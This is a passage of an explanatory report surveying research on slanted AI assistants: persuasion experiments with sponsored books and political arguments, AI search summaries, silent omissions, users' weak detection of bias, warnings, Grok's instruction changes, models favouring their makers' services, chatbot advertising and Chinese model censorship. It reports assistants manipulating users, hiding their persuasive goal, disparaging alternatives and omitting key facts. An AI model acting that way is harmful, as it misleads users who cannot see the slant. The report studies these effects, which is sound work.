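The search engine's 22.4% is too close to 20% to rule out chance. The assistant that only put sponsored books first reached 26.8%, which was not reliably better than the search engine. Telling the assistant to persuade raised the figure by 34 points with the same interface, and the five models did not differ reliably. An owner who wants to steer purchases therefore needs to change only the assistant's instructions.

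Position mattered much less here than in the SEME experiments, perhaps partly because people have their own taste in books. It may also be because Epstein's biased rankings filled nearly the whole first screen with pages favouring one candidate, while only two of the ten books on each page here were sponsored.

No group in the study saw a plain list of books with persuasive descriptions, so the results can't show whether a persuasive conversation works better than equally persuasive text.

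### How the models steered people

Salvi and colleagues then compared how the models described sponsored and unsponsored books within the same conversation. When told to persuade, the models used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for unsponsored ones. They linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often and wrote 67 more words about them. Demonstrably false praise was rare, with a difference of only 3 points between the two groups.

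The two tactics that best predicted whether people chose a sponsored book both made the other books less appealing. One was adding caveats and warnings about them, and the other was describing them flatly. These tactics seem to have worked better than praise alone, but the link may not be causal, because the models chose them in response to each conversation. People who were easier to persuade may also have prompted more of this language.

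If the effect is causal, it matters for slant, because an assistant can slant an answer using only true statements. If the assistant's owner wanted Ruth to choose a particular migraine medicine, the assistant wouldn't need to exaggerate that medicine's benefits. It could list the side effects of every alternative and describe each alternative in one dull sentence.

### Who noticed, and whether labels helped

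After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. If they had, they named the books they thought the system favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of those named books that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Most of the zeros came from people who noticed none. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive assistant reported any bias, but 80.1% of the books named by those who did were sponsored.

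Hiding the intent cut the sponsor's gain over chance from 41 points to 21, because the models gave up some of their most effective tactics. They still wrote more about the sponsored books and added caveats to the others, but they described the others flatly far less often. Even so, people chose sponsored books about twice as often as they would have by chance, and only 14.6% reported any bias.

The share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 points lower with the labels and warning. That difference could be chance, but with groups of about 400, the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a reduction of roughly 12 points. The researchers also ran the labelled group two weeks after the unlabelled one, rather than assigning people to the two at random. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning offered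 some protection in political conversations.

More strangely, the detection score reached only 35.1% when the sponsored books had labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people took the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it with the arguments they were reading. The question may partly explain the low score, since people might not call an openly labelled advertisement biased.

Finally, participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable differences between groups, and Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuaded participants wanted their books. But about two thirds of participants gave up a book for a dollar, even though the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. Many of them evidently didn't care much which book they got, and people who don't care are probably easy to steer.

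The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the swap again. In the three persuasion groups, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels, so they apparently learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels, though it may also have annoyed them.

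### A summary with the links still in view

An AI summary on a search page should sway people less than the assistant in the book experiment did, because other sources appear right below it. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested this with 2,004 American adults. Each saw a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed twelve results in random order, four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral.

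Some people saw only the results. Others also saw a summary of about 100 words. GPT-4o had written it from the same headlines and extracts, after being told to stress only the benefits or only the harms. The summary added no information to the page, so any effect came from selecting and repeating what was already there.

Summaries of benefits made attitudes more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations, and summaries of harms made them less favourable by 0.27. If you randomly picked one person who had seen a summary and one who hadn't, the first would lean further towards the summary's side about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if summaries had no effect.

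The effects on people's plans and policy support were less consistent. Summaries of harms shifted both by a little over 0.2 standard deviations, while summaries of benefits had no detectable effect on either. Summaries had a slightly stronger effect on attitudes at the top of the page than in the middle, but position made no detectable difference on the other measures. People who trusted AI more shifted more on several measures, and benefit summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the topic.

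Xu and colleagues didn't test what happens when a doubtful reader opens a source, because participants couldn't click on the results. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. In that study, 278 people judged products such as a camera and a dog leash from an AI summary and customer reviews. Whichever they read first had an outsized influence on their opinion. Reviews read second could still change that opinion, but AI summaries mostly couldn't. When the two disagreed, people sided more with the reviews. This is encouraging for people who read the sources, especially those who read them first, though participants tended to underestimate how much the summaries had influenced them.

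### Political arguments

The largest experiments on persuasion by assistants are about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Their agreement rose by 9.4 points in the average setup, and by 11.8 points with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, relative to that of people who had no such conversation.

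This study also helps fill the gap in the book experiment, because some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4.5 moved people by about 10.5 points in conversation, 3.6 more than with a written message, so about two thirds of the effect remained when people just read the model's argument.

Much of the persuasion came from facts. Models told to provide plenty of facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to information about the person added less than one point. The models in the book experiment relied more on flattering readers' tastes, which matter much more in choosing a novel than in judging a policy.

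The more persuasive setups were also less accurate. Another model checked the models' claims against the web and rated 81% of them accurate. For the March version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% under the other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate.

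The errors themselves don't seem to make the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, an article by AISI, the British government institute that led the study, suggests that models pushed to produce more and more facts may run out of reliable ones. If so, fact-checking would catch many errors but leave most of the influence. Even in the most persuasive combination, about 70% of the claims would pass a fact-check.

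Lin and colleagues (2025) found smaller effects among Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. These points measure shifts in preference, not the percentage of voters who switched. In Canada and Poland, the same method moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

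Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that about a third of the effect in Lin's study remained after a month, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% remained in theirs. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI changed both people's attitudes and their actions, but the two effects were uncorrelated.

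It is also unclear how often people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about politics. Their reluctance protects them much better from a campaign's chatbot than from an assistant they already use every day.

### When nobody tells the assistant to persuade

In all the experiments so far, the slant came from an instruction. Without one, assistants and search engines again appear to have similar effects on what people believe. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people in Britain research topics such as immigration and climate change with either an assistant or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by nearly the same amount, and the assistant's users finished 6–10% sooner.

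In a separate study, the researchers told the assistant to be persuasive or to agree with the user, and that made no difference either. The persuasive assistant argued for a randomly chosen side, so its pushes towards true and false statements could have cancelled out in the average. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the much larger political experiments.

Other studies disagree about whether an assistant's own leanings influence people. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that models told to argue for one side moved voters by more than 10 points compared with models given no such instruction. Conversations with the uninstructed models had no detectable effect, and the experiment was large enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

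Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) did find an effect in *The AI's Poker Face*. They had 616 people in Britain either talk aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far, or record their own views. People who talked to the model became more pro-feminist, even when it had no assigned position. The study tested one topic and one model, whereas Aldahoul and colleagues looked at a range of policy issues. An assistant may influence people on the few subjects where it leans strongly and consistently, but have little effect on average across all subjects.

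A change of opinion doesn't show that an assistant is slanted, because people also change their minds when they learn something. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as a standard for distinguishing learning from slanted influence. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and then votes again. The researchers had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 proposals from earlier polls with one of six assistants, none of which had instructions to persuade.

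Opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the deliberative polls, and the six assistants had very similar effects. Both results are somewhat reassuring. But the match was only a tendency across proposals, so an assistant could still be slanted on some of them, and a slant shared by all six models would also produce similar effects. Unlike the polls, the conversations didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

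### Months of use and nowhere else to look

Most of these experiments tested a single sitting, and repeated conversations could have a larger effect. As a rough calculation, suppose a person has one conversation a month that adds 10 points to their support for a policy, and 40% of the accumulated shift remains by the next one. The shift would be 14 points after the second conversation and would level off at about 17. More frequent conversations would leave less time for the effect to fade. But nobody has shown that the fifth conversation persuades as well as the first, and people might grow suspicious or bored.

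The experiments sometimes took away other sources for a short time. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books on the web, so the assistant was almost their only gateway to information for about 11 minutes. But participants could still draw on what they already knew about books. Someone who had relied on the same assistant for years might have learned much of that from it too, and no experiment has tested such a person.

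The closest evidence concerns whether people can learn that an assistant is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people answered a series of questions with either a helpful or an unhelpful assistant, which always argued for a wrong answer on the last question. When people had been told after each earlier question whether the assistant was right, the helpful assistant persuaded 67% of them to accept the wrong answer, far more than the unhelpful one did. Without that feedback, the assistant's record made no difference, and the unhelpful assistant still persuaded 48%.

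## Can users tell when an answer is slanted?

People often miss the slant in an assistant's answers, and noticing it may not be enough to protect them. A reader needs three separate abilities: noticing that an answer is slanted, working out which side it favours, and not letting it influence her more than it should. Ruth, for example, might find three paragraphs about her migraine tablets oddly positive without knowing who benefits. She might be sure that the answer favours the manufacturer and still come away reassured, because she has only the facts the assistant chose. Or, if someone had warned her beforehand, she might resist an answer in which she noticed nothing wrong.

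### Who notices

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. In one task, participants asked the model about obscure subjects, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, an American wildlife law. In the other, they played a mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and could change their budget after the model commented on it.

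The biased models swayed even people from the opposing party. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked to the liberal model took 6.6 points from public safety and gave education 5.0 more. The biased models used much the same rhetorical techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative model repeatedly stressed safety and the liberal one fairness.

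Afterwards, 54% of the people who had used a biased model said it was likely or definitely biased. This figure may overstate their ability to detect bias, because the analysis counted missed bias but not false alarms. If 40% of people would call any model biased, 54% doesn't show much skill. Participants also had to say only whether the model was biased, not in which direction.

People seem to notice slant less when they see it a phrase at a time. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About 1,000 of them had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and always favoured one side. Only 10% of those who already agreed with that side noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced. Of those who disagreed, 30% noticed,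 but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

So people are worst at spotting slant that matches their own views. This finding is a little uncertain, because participants reported their earlier opinions only after writing with the assistant, which might already have changed their views. If years of using one assistant moved Ruth's views toward its slant, she would find that slant harder to notice, though no experiment has run long enough to test this.

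People are also poor judges of their own reactions. Only about 20% of the writers who disagreed with the assistant thought it had affected their argument, compared with 34% of those who agreed. The shoppers Wang and colleagues studied made a similar mistake about AI summaries.

These rates depend on the task and on the question participants are asked, so they don't measure a fixed human ability. Few people reported bias in the search-ranking and book-choice experiments either, though participants were asked about it directly only in the book-choice experiment.

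### Why a missing fact leaves no trace

Users can check a false statement against another source, but an omission leaves them no statement to check. To notice it, they would have to know what the answer should have included, and they usually ask because they don't know.

In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) measured how often assistants leave out something important when nobody is trying to deceive the user. In one of the study's 100 everyday scenarios, a person with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain. The answer "Under an eave or awning" contains nothing false, but the person also needs a warning about carbon monoxide. Cahyono tested five models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with and without the line "Prefers short, simple answers" in their memory of the user.

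Without that line, between 4% and 16% of answers left out something critical, depending on the model. With it, the range was 12% to 64%, and between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Two other AI models graded the answers, and an omission counted only if both marked the fact absent. Brevity doesn't explain all of the omissions, because Gemini, which left out the most, once included both where to put the generator and the need to keep it at a safe distance in 23 words.

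These omissions served no sponsor, but they would look the same to the user if they had. The documents that the assistant found and rejected would expose the omissions, as would the answers that other people got, but a single conversation ordinarily includes neither.

Repeating a question reveals only some omissions. Suppose an assistant answering Ruth's question leaves out a warning about liver damage at random, one time in three. If she asks five times, she has a better than 99% chance of seeing the warning. But if the assistant follows an instruction to omit it every time, all five answers will agree, and she may take their agreement as confirmation. Asking directly about liver damage might work, since an assistant may give a fact on request that it doesn't volunteer, but she would already have to suspect that liver damage was a risk.

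An honest developer could have the assistant tell users when it leaves something out. In a harder version of Cahyono's test, the user also seemed anxious and asked the assistant to keep things simple. Gemini then left something out without saying so in 54% of its answers. Adding an instruction to keep critical information and to admit to leaving out details cut that to 5%, but the share of answers that lacked something critical fell only from 68% to 58%. A user who sees the admission can at least ask for the rest. But an owner who wanted the information left out would have no reason to add the instruction.

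### How the reader's politics affect what looks slanted

Slant is easier to see when readers can compare two answers. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers in pairs. One model's answer was an argument for abolishing the death penalty because life is always valuable, with no mention of victims' families or deterrence. Readers judged this answer left-leaning. Someone who saw it alone might not notice that other arguments were missing, but the omission would be hard to overlook next to an answer that covered both sides.

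Readers from both parties mostly agreed on the direction of the slant. Republicans saw a leftward slant in the models of all eight companies tested and Democrats saw one in those of seven, but Republicans thought it was stronger. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports a similar result from a later round. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant in all five models, though Democrats also saw it in three.

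A judgement of slant therefore depends partly on the answer and partly on where the reader thinks the middle is. Someone who says that an assistant leans left may have detected a real slant, or may simply be further to the right than the assistant. The agreement between the parties suggests that readers were responding to something in the text, but they disagreed about how slanted it was, so no single reader's impression is a good measure of the slant.

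An answer that users think is neutral may still be factually wrong, as Hall told Harrison. The study mostly avoided this problem by using questions about values. But Ruth's question has a factual answer. An assistant that gave equal weight to "the tablets are safe" and "the tablets are dangerous" might sound fair while misrepresenting the trials.

Outside politics, people who suspect that an answer is slanted may find it easier to judge the direction of the slant. Few participants in the book-choice experiment were suspicious, but those who were mostly named the right books.

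### Does knowing about the slant help?

Fisher and colleagues found no significant sign that people who recognised a model's bias resisted it any better than people who didn't. This finding is only correlational, so it doesn't show that awareness is useless. The researchers didn't randomly assign who would recognise the bias, and they asked about it only after the conversations.

Suppose that recognising bias halves a model's influence, but that people usually recognise it only when the bias is twice as strong. Those who recognised it would then shift exactly as far as everyone else, even though recognising it had halved its effect on them. The groups were also small, since dividing the roughly 190 people who used a biased model by party, by the direction of the bias and by whether they recognised it leaves about 23 per group. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few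 people to find an effect.

A better test is to warn some people at random. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, by Reed Orchinik and David Rand, reports two experiments that did this, with 3,208 Americans in all. Participants talked about housing or another political topic with a model instructed to change their minds. Before the conversation, some read a short warning that AI models can have motives beyond accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade, and that they may select information to favour one side.

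The warning cut the change in people's opinions by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 59%. The reduction was about two points on a 100-point scale, since many of the conversations hadn't moved people far. People's trust in generative AI didn't fall significantly. In the second experiment, Orchinik and Rand also told some participants which way the model would argue. This added no detectable protection, perhaps because the direction becomes obvious once a person is looking for it.

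A warning's content matters more than its prominence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a model that argued for a policy. Their views shifted by 12.6 points when they saw no label, and by 13.1 when a card and a permanent banner told them they were talking to an AI, which nearly everyone had realised anyway. When the card also quoted the model's instructions, including one to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. People who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but didn't become noticeably angrier.

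This kind of disclosure is only as reliable as the company that writes it, and people may stop reading it once they have seen it many times. Participants who were shown the model's instructions still shifted their views about half as much as people who weren't shown them.

### Why warnings failed with writing assistants

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues. The researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions on topics such as fracking and the death penalty. Weeks later, the participants wrote short essays, some of them with biased suggestions from GPT-4. Some participants got a warning before they started and others got an explanation immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift in their opinions towards the assistant's side. Across this experiment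 and an earlier one, about three quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

The wording of the warning may explain part of the difference. Science News likens it to the familiar notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which doesn't mention anyone's motives. But Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, describes it more strongly in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, saying that they told people the AI would be biased, or had been, and "nothing helped". Small changes in wording can matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people doing a medical task followed fewer of an AI's bad recommendations when its error rate was presented as a risk of error than when the same information was presented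 as a level of accuracy.

Williams-Ceci suspects that the timing was wrong and that people need the warning when they see a suggestion. That can't be the whole explanation, because Orchinik and Rand's warning also came beforehand and worked. Warnings in the middle of a task also have a drawback. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites brain-imaging evidence that people tend to disregard a message that interrupts them, and do so much less if it comes at a quieter moment.

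The task seems the most likely explanation. People in a conversation can argue back, as they did when they saw the model's instructions, whereas people writing an essay are building their own case, and any suggestion they accept becomes part of it. In the team's first experiment, on standardised testing, people who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing changed their views less than people who got them as suggestions while they wrote. However, the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions also changed their views, so adopting the assistant's words can't be the only cause. Giving the same warning to people doing each task would help show whether the task explains the difference.

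Naaman's own precaution is to use AI only after writing down what he thinks. That gives him something to compare with the assistant's version.

### Resisting good answers too

A warning may make an AI less persuasive without making people better judges. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was told to persuade people while remaining truthful. Some participants first read that its training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's leaders.

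This message cut the correction by 28%. Among people who firmly held a misconception, the share who abandoned it entirely fell from 34% to 22%. Participants were also less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions and trusted it slightly less in general. A politician who disliked an assistant's accurate answers could use the same message to make supporters less likely to give up their misconceptions. Republicans who had seen no message were already more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

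Practice at spotting tricks isn't enough by itself for users to tell when an answer is slanted. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 7,286 people, in which training helped participants recognise emotional manipulation. The training helped them tell true claims from false ones only when it came with a reminder to think about accuracy.

Suppose an assistant gives Ruth nine honest answers and one slanted one, and each would influence her equally. If a warning halves the influence of all ten, she loses half the benefit of the honest answers and avoids half the harm of the slanted one. The warning leaves her worse off if she is asking about recipes, but it may help her if she is asking about medicines and the slanted answer concerns her liver.

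## Are today's assistants slanted, and in whose favour?

Several of today's assistants give slanted answers on some subjects. The slant may favour an assistant's owner, a government or nobody in particular. There is much less evidence that anyone intended it. Finding a slant doesn't show what caused it, and even a known cause doesn't show that anyone wanted the result. Intent is clearest for Grok, because its owner, Elon Musk, publicly complained about its politics and promised to fix them.

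### When nobody obviously gains

An assistant's sources can change within a week without anyone trying to influence its users. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) is named for the way routine product decisions about which sources to retrieve, maintain or buy change what people learn. Its main example is Reddit, a discussion site where people compare products and medical treatments. Reddit supplied 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers from 18 July to 7 August 2026. On 8 August, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT turns a question into search queries, and Reddit's share started to fall, averaging 0.52% from 14 to 17 August.

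If Ruth had asked about her tablets in July and again in late August, other patients' accounts of the side effects might have disappeared from the answer without her knowing. That could have been an improvement if trial reports replaced them. Only OpenAI knows why the share fell, and the citation counts don't show whether the content of ChatGPT's answers changed, because it could find the same advice on another site. The counts also come from Promptwatch, a commercial tracker whose test questions may not match what people ask.

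Reddit's share had already dropped once, from about 10% to 2% in September 2025. Some analysts blamed Google, which had just stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once. The marketing company Semrush thought this couldn't explain the whole fall, and suggested OpenAI might have deliberately rebalanced ChatGPT's sources. After weeks of investigation, specialists still couldn't say which company was responsible.

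Assistants may also keep using a source after its owner stops maintaining it. In October 2025, Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that a language model writes and edits. DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that its editing had halted. More than 13,000 suggested corrections were still waiting in August.

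Klonick and DiResta cite an estimate that AI systems, mostly ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, have cited Grokipedia roughly 356,000 times, but they don't say how many of those citations came after April. The Verge, quoted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, calls Grokipedia a minor source overall, though a growing one. It may matter more on obscure subjects. According to Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here*, GPT-5.2 cited it nine times when The Guardian asked just over a dozen questions on topics such as Iran's political structures.

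Training data can become lopsided for equally mundane reasons. In August 2026, Google won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal records, including about 100 million emails, with a $10 million bid. The sale wasn't final when Klonick and DiResta wrote about it. They point out that healthy companies don't sell such records, so models may learn how businesses work mainly from ones that failed.

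### Musk and Grok

Grok's instructions changed several times in 2025, and its answers changed with them. In February, a new instruction kept Grok from repeating its earlier claim that Musk and Donald Trump were leading spreaders of misinformation. In May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or a picture of a dog. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI blamed the first change on a former OpenAI employee and the second on an unauthorised modification. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the May change violated its policies. The company then began publishing Grok's instructions.

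Both episodes show that a short instruction can slant an assistant's answers almost immediately, though neither shows that Musk asked for it. Published instructions may not reveal every change to an assistant. In April tests, Grok no longer repeated its criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the instructions were the same as before. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have adjusted the model itself.

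The evidence of intent is better for that summer's changes. In June, a Grok answer described right-wing violence in America as generally deadlier. After a user complained, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July, its instructions were to give "politically incorrect" answers, and a later version said not to trust the mainstream media blindly. Fortune (2025) reported an answer from that week that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

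The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how Times reporters then tested the instructions themselves, by putting 41 political questions from the research organisation NORC to Grok under the different versions xAI had used. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right. But FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as finding that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Changing the instructions evidently shifts an assistant's politics quickly but imprecisely.

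Another episode from the same month looks more like an accident. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking the newly released Grok 4 for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its log showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". When somebody else asked the same question, it looked up Grok's own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok produced a long comparison of both sides.

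Grok 4's instructions didn't tell it to consult Musk. Willison guessed that the model had worked out its opinions from knowing who built it and who owned the company. xAI gave much the same explanation four days later, and added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Grok still favoured Musk in November, when Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* reported that it also rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

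### Do assistants favour the companies that make them?

Controlled tests have found favouritism in other companies' models too. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Each question mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in an AI company, and the researchers changed only the company's name. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude. GPT models were neutral, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

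A model might reasonably treat this as a question about the named company's prospects. The researchers therefore also asked how likely it was that any company would reach human-level AI using language models, and mentioned a company only as a tag on a tweet. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave answers that favoured Anthropic. In the investment test, Claude's reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely described the estimate as biased. In the tweet test, it mostly mentioned neither.

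Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude first, which made them more likely to find its biases than those of other models, so the results don't show that Claude is the most biased. They also describe many of the biases as small. A user who sees one estimate can't detect this kind of bias, because it appears only when someone compares many answers to nearly identical questions.

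Such a preference may arise without the owner intending it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models linked positive words to their own names, companies and chief executives more than to those of competitors. When the researchers told a model that it was a different one, it favoured that one instead. If that holds generally, a company could slant its assistant just by telling it who made it. This would also fit Willison's guess about Grok.

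A test of the code that models write comes closer to the self-preferencing of the airlines and Amazon, because the model's owner has something to sell. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to write programs that needed an outside service, such as storage or translation, offered by several companies. On one messaging task, every model used Google's service except Amazon's models, which used Amazon's. A Google model's choice of Google's service therefore doesn't by itself show bias.

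The researchers therefore compared each model with three models from companies that had no stake in any of the services. If a Google model chose Google in 60% of programs and the comparison models did so in 45%, its bias would be 15 percentage points. Six of the ten models from companies with a stake showed a reliable bias when writing single pieces of code. The bias was usually stronger when a model worked as an agent, building a ten-file project on its own.

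| Model | Whose services it favoured | Bias in single pieces of code | Bias in ten-file projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 18.8 points | 39.2 points |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 12.2 points | 30.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI and Microsoft | 7.9 points | 18.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Below zero | 16.3 points |

Early choices also tended to persist. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for a project's first file, Google's services made up 90.3% of the choices in later files that didn't depend on it. Showing the models a list of alternatives didn't reliably reduce the bias. Catal and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of intent, and a company's models may have been trained on more of its own documentation. Whatever the cause, the customer gets the same program and may not examine it closely. In an earlier study, *The Invisible Hand* (2025), 87%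 of participants didn't notice that a model had replaced the service in their code with another company's.

### Advertisers

Advertising now pays for some of the answers assistants give, though nobody has yet shown that it changes them. OpenAI started showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that revenue from them had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. By October, the adverts were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

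The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as promising that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you". OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* adds that adverts are always clearly labelled, and that people can avoid them by paying for a more expensive plan or accepting fewer free messages.

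The adverts still depend on the conversation. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that infers what the user wants from several turns of a conversation, runs an auction and places the winning adverts. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also tested adverts that appear while users wait for a reply.

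A company could keep Altman's promise and still have a reason to steer people. If conversations about shopping earn more than conversations about history, the company gains from an assistant that often brings up things to buy, even if no advertiser has paid for any sentence. There is no evidence that OpenAI has acted on this possible incentive.

A newer product makes adverts harder to tell apart from answers. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which are assistants that users can talk to after clicking the sponsor's advert. These resemble the openly persuasive assistant in the book experiment, which swayed many people despite labels and a warning. However, someone who has clicked an advert at least knows that a seller is involved.

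### What Chinese models leave out

China's 2023 rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%.

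Users are less likely to notice an answer that leaves out the main fact than a refusal. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model replied that the government manages the internet according to law, and didn't mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers missed the key facts completely, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. The rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the American range.

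Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove the law caused these differences, since Chinese models also have different training data and customers. But the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. The model's country of origin also mattered more than the language of the question, which is hard to explain by Chinese-language training data alone.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied only where each request was set. Chinese models refused more often when the political activity was in China than in a foreign or fictional country. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found the same priority among China's internet censors, who tolerated much criticism but suppressed posts that could bring crowds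 together. General caution wouldn't produce this pattern, though Liu and colleagues can't say at what stage of development the models acquired it.

Not all Chinese models refuse so much. *R1dacted* (2025) found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 sensitive prompts. Refusals are also common outside China. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused a very large share of questions about political figures when asked in Russian. Some of the answers counted as refusals, however, may only have meant that the model didn't recognise the name.

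### How state media reaches everyone else's models

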